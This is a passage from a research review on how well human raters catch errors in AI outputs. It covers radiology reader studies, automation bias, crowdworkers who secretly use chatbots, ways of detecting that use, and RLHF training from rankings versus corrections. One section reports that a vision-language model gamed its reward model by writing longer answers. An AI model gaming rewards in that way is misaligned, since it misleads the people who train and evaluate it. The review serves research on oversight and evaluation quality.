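Raters who don't know the subject can accept a false claim about a still image however closely they look, just as they can with video. Suppose a model captions a photograph "A Cooper's hawk with a grey back sits on a fence". Anyone can check the fence and the grey back, but a sharp-shinned hawk looks almost the same, and zooming in won't help a rater who has never learned how the two birds' tails differ. A lay rater also can't judge "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) under a chest X-ray. They may even mark a correct claim wrong because the fluid is on the right of the picture, where X-rays show the patient's left side.

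Adding more lay raters doesn't solve this. If they accept 95% of both correct and incorrect species names, you can't tell from their votes which names are wrong, even by combining ten raters' votes with Dawid-Skene weighting. Two such raters would still agree about 90% of the time.

### How a reader study works

Medical researchers measure expert judgement with reader studies. Several qualified readers judge the same cases, and the researchers compare their answers with a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth. For mammograms (breast X-rays), a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a woman counts as healthy if no cancer appears in the next two or three years. Where no such test exists, a panel of experts decides, so the reference includes any mistakes the panel members share. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the share of diseased cases that readers report, and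 specificity is the share of healthy cases that they clear.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The gap gives readers time to forget the cases, but anything else that changes in those weeks will look like an effect of the AI. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, reduced this problem by having readers alternate between working with and without AI. Some researchers use sham AI results so that they can choose which ones are wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists sham results for 90 chest X-rays and made 12 of them wrong.

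Half of the mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study came from women with cancer. In North American screening the share is about 0.4%, according to comments by the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People miss targets more often when they are rare, so sensitivity is probably lower in everyday screening than in reader studies.

### Finding errors in radiology reports

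Most studies that insert errors into radiology reports give readers only the text. Gertz and colleagues inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors on average, while attending radiologists and residents (doctors still in training) caught 80%. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, readers caught only 33 to 69% of the factual errors in reports on head scans.

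Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, published the most detailed results. Twelve radiologists read 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained one or two inserted errors. The table averages four readers at each level:

| Type of inserted error | Senior | Attending | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right confusion (18 errors) | 88% | 75% | 57% |
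| Wrong word (8) | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling (14) | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Missing word or finding (12) | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Other, such as millimetres for centimetres (12) | 77% | 65% | 23% |
| All (64) | 81% | 68% | 45% |

(One attending's published error counts by type add up to three fewer than the attending's total, so that column may be slightly too low.) Readers raised false alarms on only 2 to 8% of the reports.

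The researchers also used 50 reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals. One resident caught 62% of the 60 errors in them and one attending caught 72%. These errors presumably arose in ordinary work, and they seem to have been no harder to find than the inserted ones. But hospital reviewers had already found them once, so the set would have excluded the errors that are hardest to spot.

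All of these studies measured proofreading. A reader can catch a left-right error without looking at the image if the report has the left little finger in one section and the right in the next. If a model puts the fracture in the wrong hand throughout, the text is consistent, and the reader can find the error only by checking the image. High scores in these tests are therefore weak evidence that radiologists would catch a vision-language model's mistakes.

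In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 300 altered CT reports with the correct originals rather than with the scans. They did not know how many errors a model had inserted into each report (between none and seven). On average, they logged 70 to 84% as many errors as the model had inserted. Some of the errors they logged may not have been inserted ones, so the share of inserted errors they caught could be lower. People seem to miss a good number of errors in a long report even when they have the correct version to compare it with.

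Acosta and colleagues showed three readers (one board-certified radiologist and two residents) the images from 20 chest CT scans and had them write reports, starting from either a standard template for a normal scan or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three inserted errors. An experienced radiologist then reviewed the signed reports. The averages imply about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that started from drafts and about 11 in the 29 that started from the template. The difference was not statistically significant.

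Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the inserted errors readers removed, but the numbers allow a rough estimate. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained errors, so there were between 15 and 45 inserted errors. If all of them were significant, readers removed at least 47% if there were 15 and at least 82% if there were 45. The estimate also assumes that one reviewer found every error that remained. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, whether or not it was right, which should help readers notice invented findings but not missing ones.

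With AI drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Drafts also saved time in hospitals, where radiologists took 160 seconds per X-ray with an AI draft and 189 without, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025). A peer review of 800 cases found no difference in accuracy. But a review of that size could easily miss a rise in serious errors from, say, 5% of reports without drafts to 8% with them.

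Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes another study, in which five radiologists approved a growing share of AI reports without changes as they worked through 756 chest X-rays. The researchers suggest that the radiologists' confidence grew. Nothing indicates that the reports improved during the study, so the added confidence may not have been justified.

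### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known test with mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues ran (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

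*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used brain scans to look for bulges in the arteries. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm. The two studies give these results by experience:

| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
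| Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Scans called unremarkable, no AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| The same scans, with a false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |

The mammogram figures overstate how much wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy, because they compare it with accuracy when the suggestions were right. Right suggestions presumably helped readers, so accuracy without any AI was probably below 80%. The aneurysm study makes the proper comparison, with readings done without AI, and its very experienced readers didn't change their ratings overall. However, each of its percentages is based on only 30 ratings.

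The newest mammography study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested ten British screening readers with a real AI product and tracked their eye movements. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But when it had marked a healthy breast as suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they raised fewer false alarms than they had without AI.

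Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses the eye-tracking data to explain the lower sensitivity, saying that readers searched less when the AI raised no alarm. That seems too strong, because in the missed cancer cases readers' eyes settled on a point only slightly less often (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47), while sensitivity nearly halved. Readers may also have become more reluctant to report cancer in the second round, for whatever reason, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. A group that read the cases twice without AI would show how much of the change came from the AI.

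Timing data from routine work suggest that readers relax when AI finds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for images it classified as normal, but made no difference for images with findings. For a rater checking a caption, an omission is the equivalent of AI flagging nothing on an X-ray.

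Readers don't always trust AI more than people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (81% versus 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

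Good explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Song and colleagues gave ten readers 100 chest imaging cases with diagnoses and reasons from OpenAI models, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Higher-quality reasons made readers less likely to reject correct diagnoses but raised their odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. Greater expertise roughly halved those odds. In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lung lining for a different cancer but gave good reasons, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

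AI can still improve readers' results overall if it is right often enough. Radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. If *q* is the share of cancers that the AI misses,

change in sensitivity = (1 − q) × gain when the AI finds the cancer − q × loss when it misses it

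In Taib and colleagues' study, AI lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 points on the cancers it missed. If it raised sensitivity by 7 points on the cancers it found (an invented figure), readers' overall sensitivity would rise as long as the AI missed fewer than 18% of cancers. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that it missed 14 of 40, or 35%, which is useful for studying the effect of misses but not for judging the product.

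### Birds and blood cells

Knowledge of the subject matters for bird photographs too. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) built a collection of 48,562 photographs of North American birds in 555 categories with the help of unpaid volunteers who knew birds well. The volunteers were significantly more accurate than paid workers on Mechanical Turk. Bird experts also checked the labels in two popular image datasets and found that at least 4% were wrong.

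A label error rate of 4% is tolerable in training data, but it distorts tests of good models. If a model names 50 of 1,000 birds wrongly and 40 of the labels are wrong, about 44% of the disagreements come from label errors. A project that pays lay raters to settle those disagreements will gain little, since the raters may confuse the same species as the original labellers. It might do better to recruit from a birdwatching club.

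Lay raters do better when they can learn, at least partly, to tell the categories apart. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment with blood cells, participants got feedback, and combining nine people's answers reduced the share of cancerous cells they missed. The combined answers still missed 28%, which would be unacceptable for most medical uses. Combining answers helps here because each person can tell the cells apart to some extent, unlike the raters who accept every species name.

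Specialists who read microscope images are also susceptible to automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

People can check many claims about scientific charts without specialist knowledge, but they still get some of these wrong, as with the harder *CharXiv* questions. Lay readers are presumably less accurate on claims that require knowledge of the field, such as whether a curve shows that a drug works.

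### How far experts agree

Sending a claim to an expert doesn't guarantee the right answer. For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 200 possible errors that language models had flagged in real reports, 50 of each type:

| Type of possible error | Both confirmed it | Only one confirmed it | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
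| Transcription | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Left-right | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| Negation | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Change since an earlier scan | 15 | 31 | 4 |

The radiologists disagreed on almost two thirds of the models' flags about change over time. Of these flags, 92% count as correct if one radiologist's confirmation is enough, but only 30% do if two are required.

Experts also disagree about which errors matter. The model in Corbière and colleagues' study was supposed to insert only clinically significant errors, but the radiologists judged just 29% of the errors they logged to be significant. In Shen and colleagues' study, agreement between pairs of radiologists (kappa) ranged from 0.02, barely better than chance, to 0.66.

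A single radiologist's report is therefore an unreliable standard for scoring a model. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three chest specialists rated reports without knowing who or what had written them. They seriously disagreed with the original radiologist's report in 13.9% of their ratings, compared with 5.3% for the best of five AI models and 43% for the worst. Scoring the best model against the original reports would have penalised it for some findings that it got right and the radiologist got wrong.

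### Training, cost and routing

The radiology results suggest that a short course would not turn lay raters into adequate checkers. In Shen and colleagues' study, residents, who already have medical degrees, caught 45% of the inserted errors, compared with 81% for senior radiologists. Examples may help with narrow tasks, however. Six of the 12 radiologists worked in a condition meant to match that of a model given six example reports. They caught 85% of the left-right errors, compared with 61% for the other six, but the examples may not explain the difference because the groups consisted of different people. A course for bird raters could concentrate on the few pairs of species that a model often confuses.

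Having experts check every caption would cost too much, so a project has to decide which claims to send to them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that the fastest reader in Gertz and colleagues' study took 25 seconds per report at a cost of $0.42, or about $60 an hour. At that rate, the 435 seconds that Acosta and colleagues' readers took to check and edit a draft against a CT scan would cost about $7.

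The simplest rule is to assign claims by type. Lay raters check visible details, such as the fence and the grey back, and someone qualified checks every species name or diagnosis. Asking raters to pass on only the claims they feel unsure about is riskier, because people don't always notice that they lack the knowledge to judge. Of the 12 EduPanel experts who accepted the biology mistake, only one mentioned lacking that knowledge.

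A project can also use the AI's estimate of its own reliability to decide which cases a person checks. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that estimates how reliable its reading of a mammogram is. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of the women it cleared were healthy. The second figure is low for screening. In a population where 0.4% of women have cancer, clearing everyone would be right 99.6% of the time. The test must have included far more cancers than normal screening does, so its results don't show how many cases the system would pass to a radiologist in practice.

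Disagreement between a person and an AI is a more promising signal of error. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study of 3,856 CT scans from routine hospital work. An AI system read the scans without showing its results to the radiologists, and specialists reviewed only the scans where the AI and the radiologists disagreed. The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 30 that the AI missed.

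The published percentages imply that the specialists had to review only about 140 scans, less than 4% of the total, and that about 60% of those contained an aneurysm. This high share also counters the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe points out that letting AI clear the easiest half of all mammograms would do much less, because the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8% in the remaining mammograms.

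Routing by disagreement can't catch what both sides miss. The study puts the radiologists' sensitivity at 71.8% and the AI's at 84.6%, which assumes that every aneurysm was found by at least one of them. The percentages imply that both found about 110, so capture-recapture gives an estimate of the rest:

aneurysms missed by both ≈ (55 × 30) / 110 = 15

With those included, the sensitivities fall to about 67% and 79%. The true number of aneurysms that both missed is probably higher than 15, because small aneurysms are hard for both to detect. Checking a sample of the scans that both called clear would test this, but a random tenth of those scans would contain only one or two of the 15.

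## Field studies of crowdworkers who secretly use AI

Comparing a person's judgement with an AI system's, as in the study of missed aneurysms, exposes errors only if the person worked without AI. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, usually at home, and can easily give a task to a chatbot without telling anyone. A rater checking the street caption could screenshot the picture and text, ask a chatbot which claims are wrong, and submit its answer.

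### How AI-made labels hide errors

The chatbot a rater uses may be the model that wrote the caption, or one that misreads the same things. The leading models in DetailVerifyBench found only 9 to 16% of the natural errors, so a rater who relied on one of them would miss most of those errors.

If two raters secretly use the same chatbot, their agreement won't reveal the errors it missed. Suppose a batch of captions contains 100 errors, and the chatbot flags the same 12 for both raters. The raters agree perfectly, and capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between raters, gives (12 × 12)/12 = 12. They seem to have found every error, but they missed 88.

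Secret use also removes the benefit of combining workers' labels with an AI's. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 415 workers sorted 3,177 pieces of text from scientific abstracts by role, such as background or method. The workers' combined labels were at most 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4's were 83.6% accurate. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to as much as 87.5%, because the workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the rest. If the workers had secretly copied GPT-4, combining the labels would have added almost nothing to accuracy.

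The damage may also be hard to detect later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted preference labels used to train models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the training signal but barely changed the standard accuracy measure. Those labels were not made by AI, so this is only indirect evidence.

### The 2023 studies of text summaries

The best-known estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for language models. They then trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from summaries people had written for an earlier study. It classified 15 of the 46 new summaries (33%) as AI-written with a strict threshold and 21 (46%)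 with a looser one. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded typing and pasting. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They pasted text into the other 41, but often only phrases from the abstract. The classifier flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract as AI-written. The two methods therefore support each other, though neither proves that a particular worker used AI.

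In a follow-up on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the share at 33 to 35%. They then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing it. The estimated shares of AI-written summaries were as follows:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
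|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, and also making it harder to use, cut its use by over 40%, but about one summary in six was still AI-written. The request also led people who wrote their own summaries to include less of the essential information. Workers' own reports of AI use were unreliable. Of 31 workers with clear signs of AI use, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

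The AI-written summaries kept more of the key terms than the human ones (40% versus 31%), so a quality check would not have caught them. The AI-written summaries were also much more similar to each other than the human ones were.

Both studies concern text and date from mid-2023, when showing the text as an image still made it harder for workers to use a chatbot. Today a worker can give a chatbot a screenshot.

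### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a five-minute survey about drones, run on two platforms in summer 2025. Xu and Malkin counted participants as AI users if they admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in outside text. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk were AI users. Some of the admissions on Mechanical Turk may have come from people clicking at random.

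A newer concern is AI agents that can fill in a whole survey by themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. The five tests that worked well checked for unnatural typing, answers that few people would know, obedience to instructions in invisible text (two tests), and signs of automation in the browser. Tests that involved pictures or sound were not among the five.

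Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific, which is not significantly higher, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. (Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures matter less for new projects.)

An agent whose designer knew the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That cost is reassuring for short surveys but less so for detailed visual work, which can pay more per task. At $15 an hour, a worker would earn $4.50 for the 18 minutes that Ananthram and colleagues' students needed to mark up one description.

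Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had the most direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched these histories to 712,930 submissions the workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one.

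| Study | Task | What was counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Summaries | Summaries classified as AI-written | – | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Summaries | Summaries classified as AI-written | 33–35% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | Opinion survey | People who pasted or admitted AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Survey with AI tests | People who failed a test | 6% | 41% |
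| Sehgal and colleagues | Studies of all kinds | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1% | – |

The low figure from Sehgal and colleagues is consistent with the high ones for summaries, since most studies on Prolific are less suited to a chatbot than summarizing is. Their estimate could be too high because they studied only regular ChatGPT users, or too low because they had no histories from other chatbots.

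An average of 1% can also hide a serious problem in a single project, because 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. SHEEP had about 12 annotators per language and three per response, so one annotator who used AI for everything would affect about a quarter of the responses.

### What is known about visual work

No published study appears to have measured how often workers secretly use AI to describe images, answer questions about them or choose between two answers. Sehgal and colleagues probably have some such tasks in their data, but they don't report a separate figure for them.

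They also found that just over half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so raters may use AI even for labelling work that requires little writing. AI use was more common in longer tasks. Raters are therefore probably more likely to use a chatbot to check a 300-word caption than to judge whether one jacket is red, which takes less time than asking the chatbot.

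How much secret chatbot use reduces error detection depends heavily on how common it is, which is unknown. Suppose an unaided rater catches 70 of 100 errors and a chatbot catches 12. If workers used the chatbot for 1% of checks, the average share of errors caught would fall only from 70% to 69%. At 30% of checks it would fall to 53%, and at 84% to 21%.

### Countermeasures and how they fail

The best-known countermeasure in visual work is to have people describe images aloud. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to speak about each image for 60 to 90 seconds to build a collection of 712,000 captioned images. They kept the recordings as proof that no vision-language model had written the descriptions. Speaking also makes cheating less worthwhile, because reading a chatbot's caption aloud takes about as long as describing the picture, and the worker has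 to get the caption first.

But a recording proves only that someone said the words, and an annotator who wants to avoid thinking can still read out a chatbot's text. Errors can also enter later, because a language model that couldn't see the images turned the transcripts into captions. For the video captions in *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software merged the spoken descriptions with captions that a model had written for individual frames. The recordings therefore can't be used to verify everything in the final captions, which average 924 words. Raters who check captions could explain each verdict aloud, but this seems untested.

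Keystroke logs detect AI use best when the task requires writing. A rater who ticks "correct" or "incorrect" types nothing, and Xu and Malkin found almost the same number of mouse clicks among suspected AI users as among others. Flagging workers who often switched browser tabs raised many false alarms and missed many suspected users. A worker who photographs the screen with a phone to consult an AI leaves no keystrokes or tab switches.

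Completion time can also be a misleading sign of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-made answers, and 64% of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than others, with a median of 10 minutes against 6, although the difference was not statistically significant.

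Disabling copy and paste can lower the quality of the work and hide evidence of AI use. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of workers still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke records were missing for 13.7%, possibly because those workers had tampered with the page. In a separate test, the Claude browser agent filled in forms without producing any paste or keyboard events, though the lack of keyboard events was itself a clue that AI was used.

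A project could also include images that models are known to misread and look for raters who repeat the model's mistake. Suppose a popular model misreads such an image 60% of the time, people working without AI make the same mistake 10% of the time, and 1% of raters use the model. A rater who makes the mistake on one image has only a 6% chance of being an AI user. If they make it on three images out of three, the chance rises to 69%, assuming that mistakes on different images are independent. But honest raters with poor eyesight or a small screen may well make several of these mistakes, so refusing payment on this evidence alone would still be unfair. The images also stop being useful when a new model reads them correctly.

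A web page can reveal the answer to a question about an image. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, built a survey with picture questions and an image-based attention check. Agents running on small language models that can't process images passed the check every time, because the page's code contained enough clues. A file name such as "brown_jacket.jpg" could provide similar clues in a captioning project.

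Supervision makes secret use harder but costs more. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort, and locked-down browsers like those used for online exams. Neither stops someone from using AI on a second device. Working in a supervised office would make that riskier, but would limit a project to people who can come in. Some of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues prefer small in-house teams whose work they check at random.

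Payment currently does little to deter AI use. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues studied, workers were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that researchers had approved or rejected, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI. AI use was also more common in better-paid studies, so higher pay alone may not reduce it.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a bonus scheme that pays annotators extra for error-free work and reviewers extra for correcting mistakes. This rewards careful checking, but it can also reward secret AI use when the AI is more accurate than the worker. If a reviewer uses the same chatbot as the annotator, both may earn a bonus for work that still contains errors.

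### Secret use and disclosed assistance

Some projects openly give raters AI help. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model lists possible faults in generated images, and annotators tick those that apply or add their own. These annotators may also overlook faults that the model missed, but researchers know which suggestions came from the model, so they can have some images checked without suggestions and measure the difference. When raters use AI secretly, researchers count the model's answer as an independent human judgement.

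Workers required to disclose AI use may hide it or give up useful help if they fear that admitting it will lose them work. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often, and performed worse, when the person evaluating them for a contract extension could see how much they relied on AI.

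## Training experiments with pairwise rankings and segment corrections

Errors that raters miss make benchmark scores wrong and, in training data, can affect what the next model writes. Two projects from 2023 trained models on the two main forms of human feedback. Raters ranked whole answers for LLaVA-RLHF and rewrote the faulty words for RLHF-V.

### Learning from rankings

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a vision-language model wrote two versions of an answer in each of 10,000 conversations about images. Crowdworkers chose the version with fewer hallucinations or, if they saw no difference, the more helpful one. The judgements cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

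The researchers used them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. Its training loss is small when it scores the better answer well above the worse one:

loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The main model then answered about 72,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well.

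This didn't reduce hallucinations at first. The rankings recorded which answer was better but not which claim made the difference, and the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. The main model learned to get higher scores from the reward model by writing longer answers. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the general quality of answers, rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, stayed at 1.8.

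Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human-written captions for each photograph. They also added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1. The experiment can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties, but the 10,000 rankings alone were not enough to reach that score.

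### Learning from corrections

Yu and colleagues collected answers from Muffin, a model with 13 billion parameters, to 1,400 prompts and had annotators rewrite whatever was wrong. The corrected responses average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or one for every 24 words, for a total of about 3,700 corrections. Of these, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other things. As with VisionHall, these shares don't show which types of error the annotators missed.

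The case for corrections starts from what separates a preferred response from a rejected one:

difference = true preference + shallow bias + wording noise

Suppose a rater prefers an answer that gives the correct price of the soup, $8, to one that gives $6. The better answer is also longer and describes the bakery as "charming" rather than "cosy". The rater's true preference is for the correct price, and the choice of adjective is noise. If preferred answers tend to be longer, length is a shallow bias, because a model can learn to write more instead of reading prices correctly, much as LLaVA-RLHF did at first. If the rater instead changes only "$6" to "$8", the price is the only difference the model can learn from.

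*DCRM* (2025) turns a similar idea into a measure for choosing training pairs. The measure divides the desired difference between two responses by their total difference, both in wording and in the probability the model assigns to them. The hypothesis is that training works better when this ratio is high, which would favour small corrections.

RLHF-V does without a reward model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves:

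loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

In this formula, y₁ is the corrected response and y₂ the original one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The constant β, here 0.5, sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in π relative to π₀. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected response and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.41.

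The loss depends only on how much the probability of the corrected response changes relative to that of the original. It would also be 0.41 if the corrected response became half as likely as before and the original one-eighth as likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports experiments in which both probabilities fell. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the corrected sentence.

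The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, which are words or parts of words. Plain DPO counts every token equally. The dense variant in RLHF-V uses a weighted average, in which each corrected token counts γ times as much as an unchanged one:

score = (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens) / (U + γC)

The sums are of log-probabilities, and U and C are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. In a response with 60 unchanged and 5 corrected tokens, the corrected ones make up 5/65, or 8%, of the weight in plain DPO and 25/85, or 29%, in the dense variant.

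The practical effect is probably smaller than those percentages suggest, because the loss compares two responses that share most of their text. The responses are identical up to the first correction, so the tokens before it have the same probabilities in both and cancel out in plain DPO. If the only correction changes "$6" to "$8", most of the training signal already comes from the price. The extra weight could matter more in a response with several corrections, because the text after the first one no longer cancels exactly.

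### How much of the improvement came from the corrections

RLHF-V's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate. This is the relative fall in the share of responses with an object error, from 33.6% to 21.9%, when people checked answers to 146 prompts. The share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%. On Object HalBench, which automatically compares long descriptions with a list of the objects in each photograph, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On MMHal-Bench, where people checked the responses for hallucinations, the share with at least one fell from 68.8% to 52.1%. The 146 prompts come from these two benchmarks, so the three sets of results are not independent.

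Yu and colleagues changed more than the feedback. They also trained Muffin on VQAv2, a large collection of questions about images with short human answers, and stopped cropping images at random during training. (Cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which teaches a model to describe things it can't see.) Later in the paper they test versions without some of these changes. The counts below follow from their percentages:

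| Responses with an error, of 146 | Object | Position | Number | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the original model | 49 | 24 | 38 | 109 |
| With question-answering data only | 50 | 25 | 25 | 95 |
| With corrections and plain DPO | 32 | 17 | 17 | 84 |
| With corrections and dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 32 | 11 | 21 | 81 |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 27 | 20 | 21 | 87 |

Half of the fall from 109 to 81 happened without any corrections. The question-answering data account for most of the improvement on numbers, perhaps because VQAv2 has many counting questions. The model improved on objects and positions only with the corrections.

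The dense loss seems to have added little. It produced three fewer responses with errors than plain DPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it did slightly worse on numbers. Even the drop from 95 to 81 is about as large as chance could produce between two separate samples of 146, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more conclusive. Testing more prompts wouldn't reveal errors that both the annotators and the people who checked these answers tend to overlook.

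RLHF-V is best known for beating LLaVA-RLHF while using 1,400 annotated prompts to LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000. In the same human evaluation, 55.5% of RLHF-V's responses had an error, compared with 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's. But the two systems had different base models, training methods and additional data, so the result is weak evidence about which form of feedback works better.

Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replacing their corrections with 2,200 of the rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. Training on just 200 corrections gave about the same hallucination rate as training on all 2,200 rankings. However, the corrections were of Muffin's own answers, whereas the rankings were of answers from a LLaVA model. The researchers' data and method reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin. Some of the apparent advantage of corrections may therefore come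 from training a model on corrections of its own answers.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

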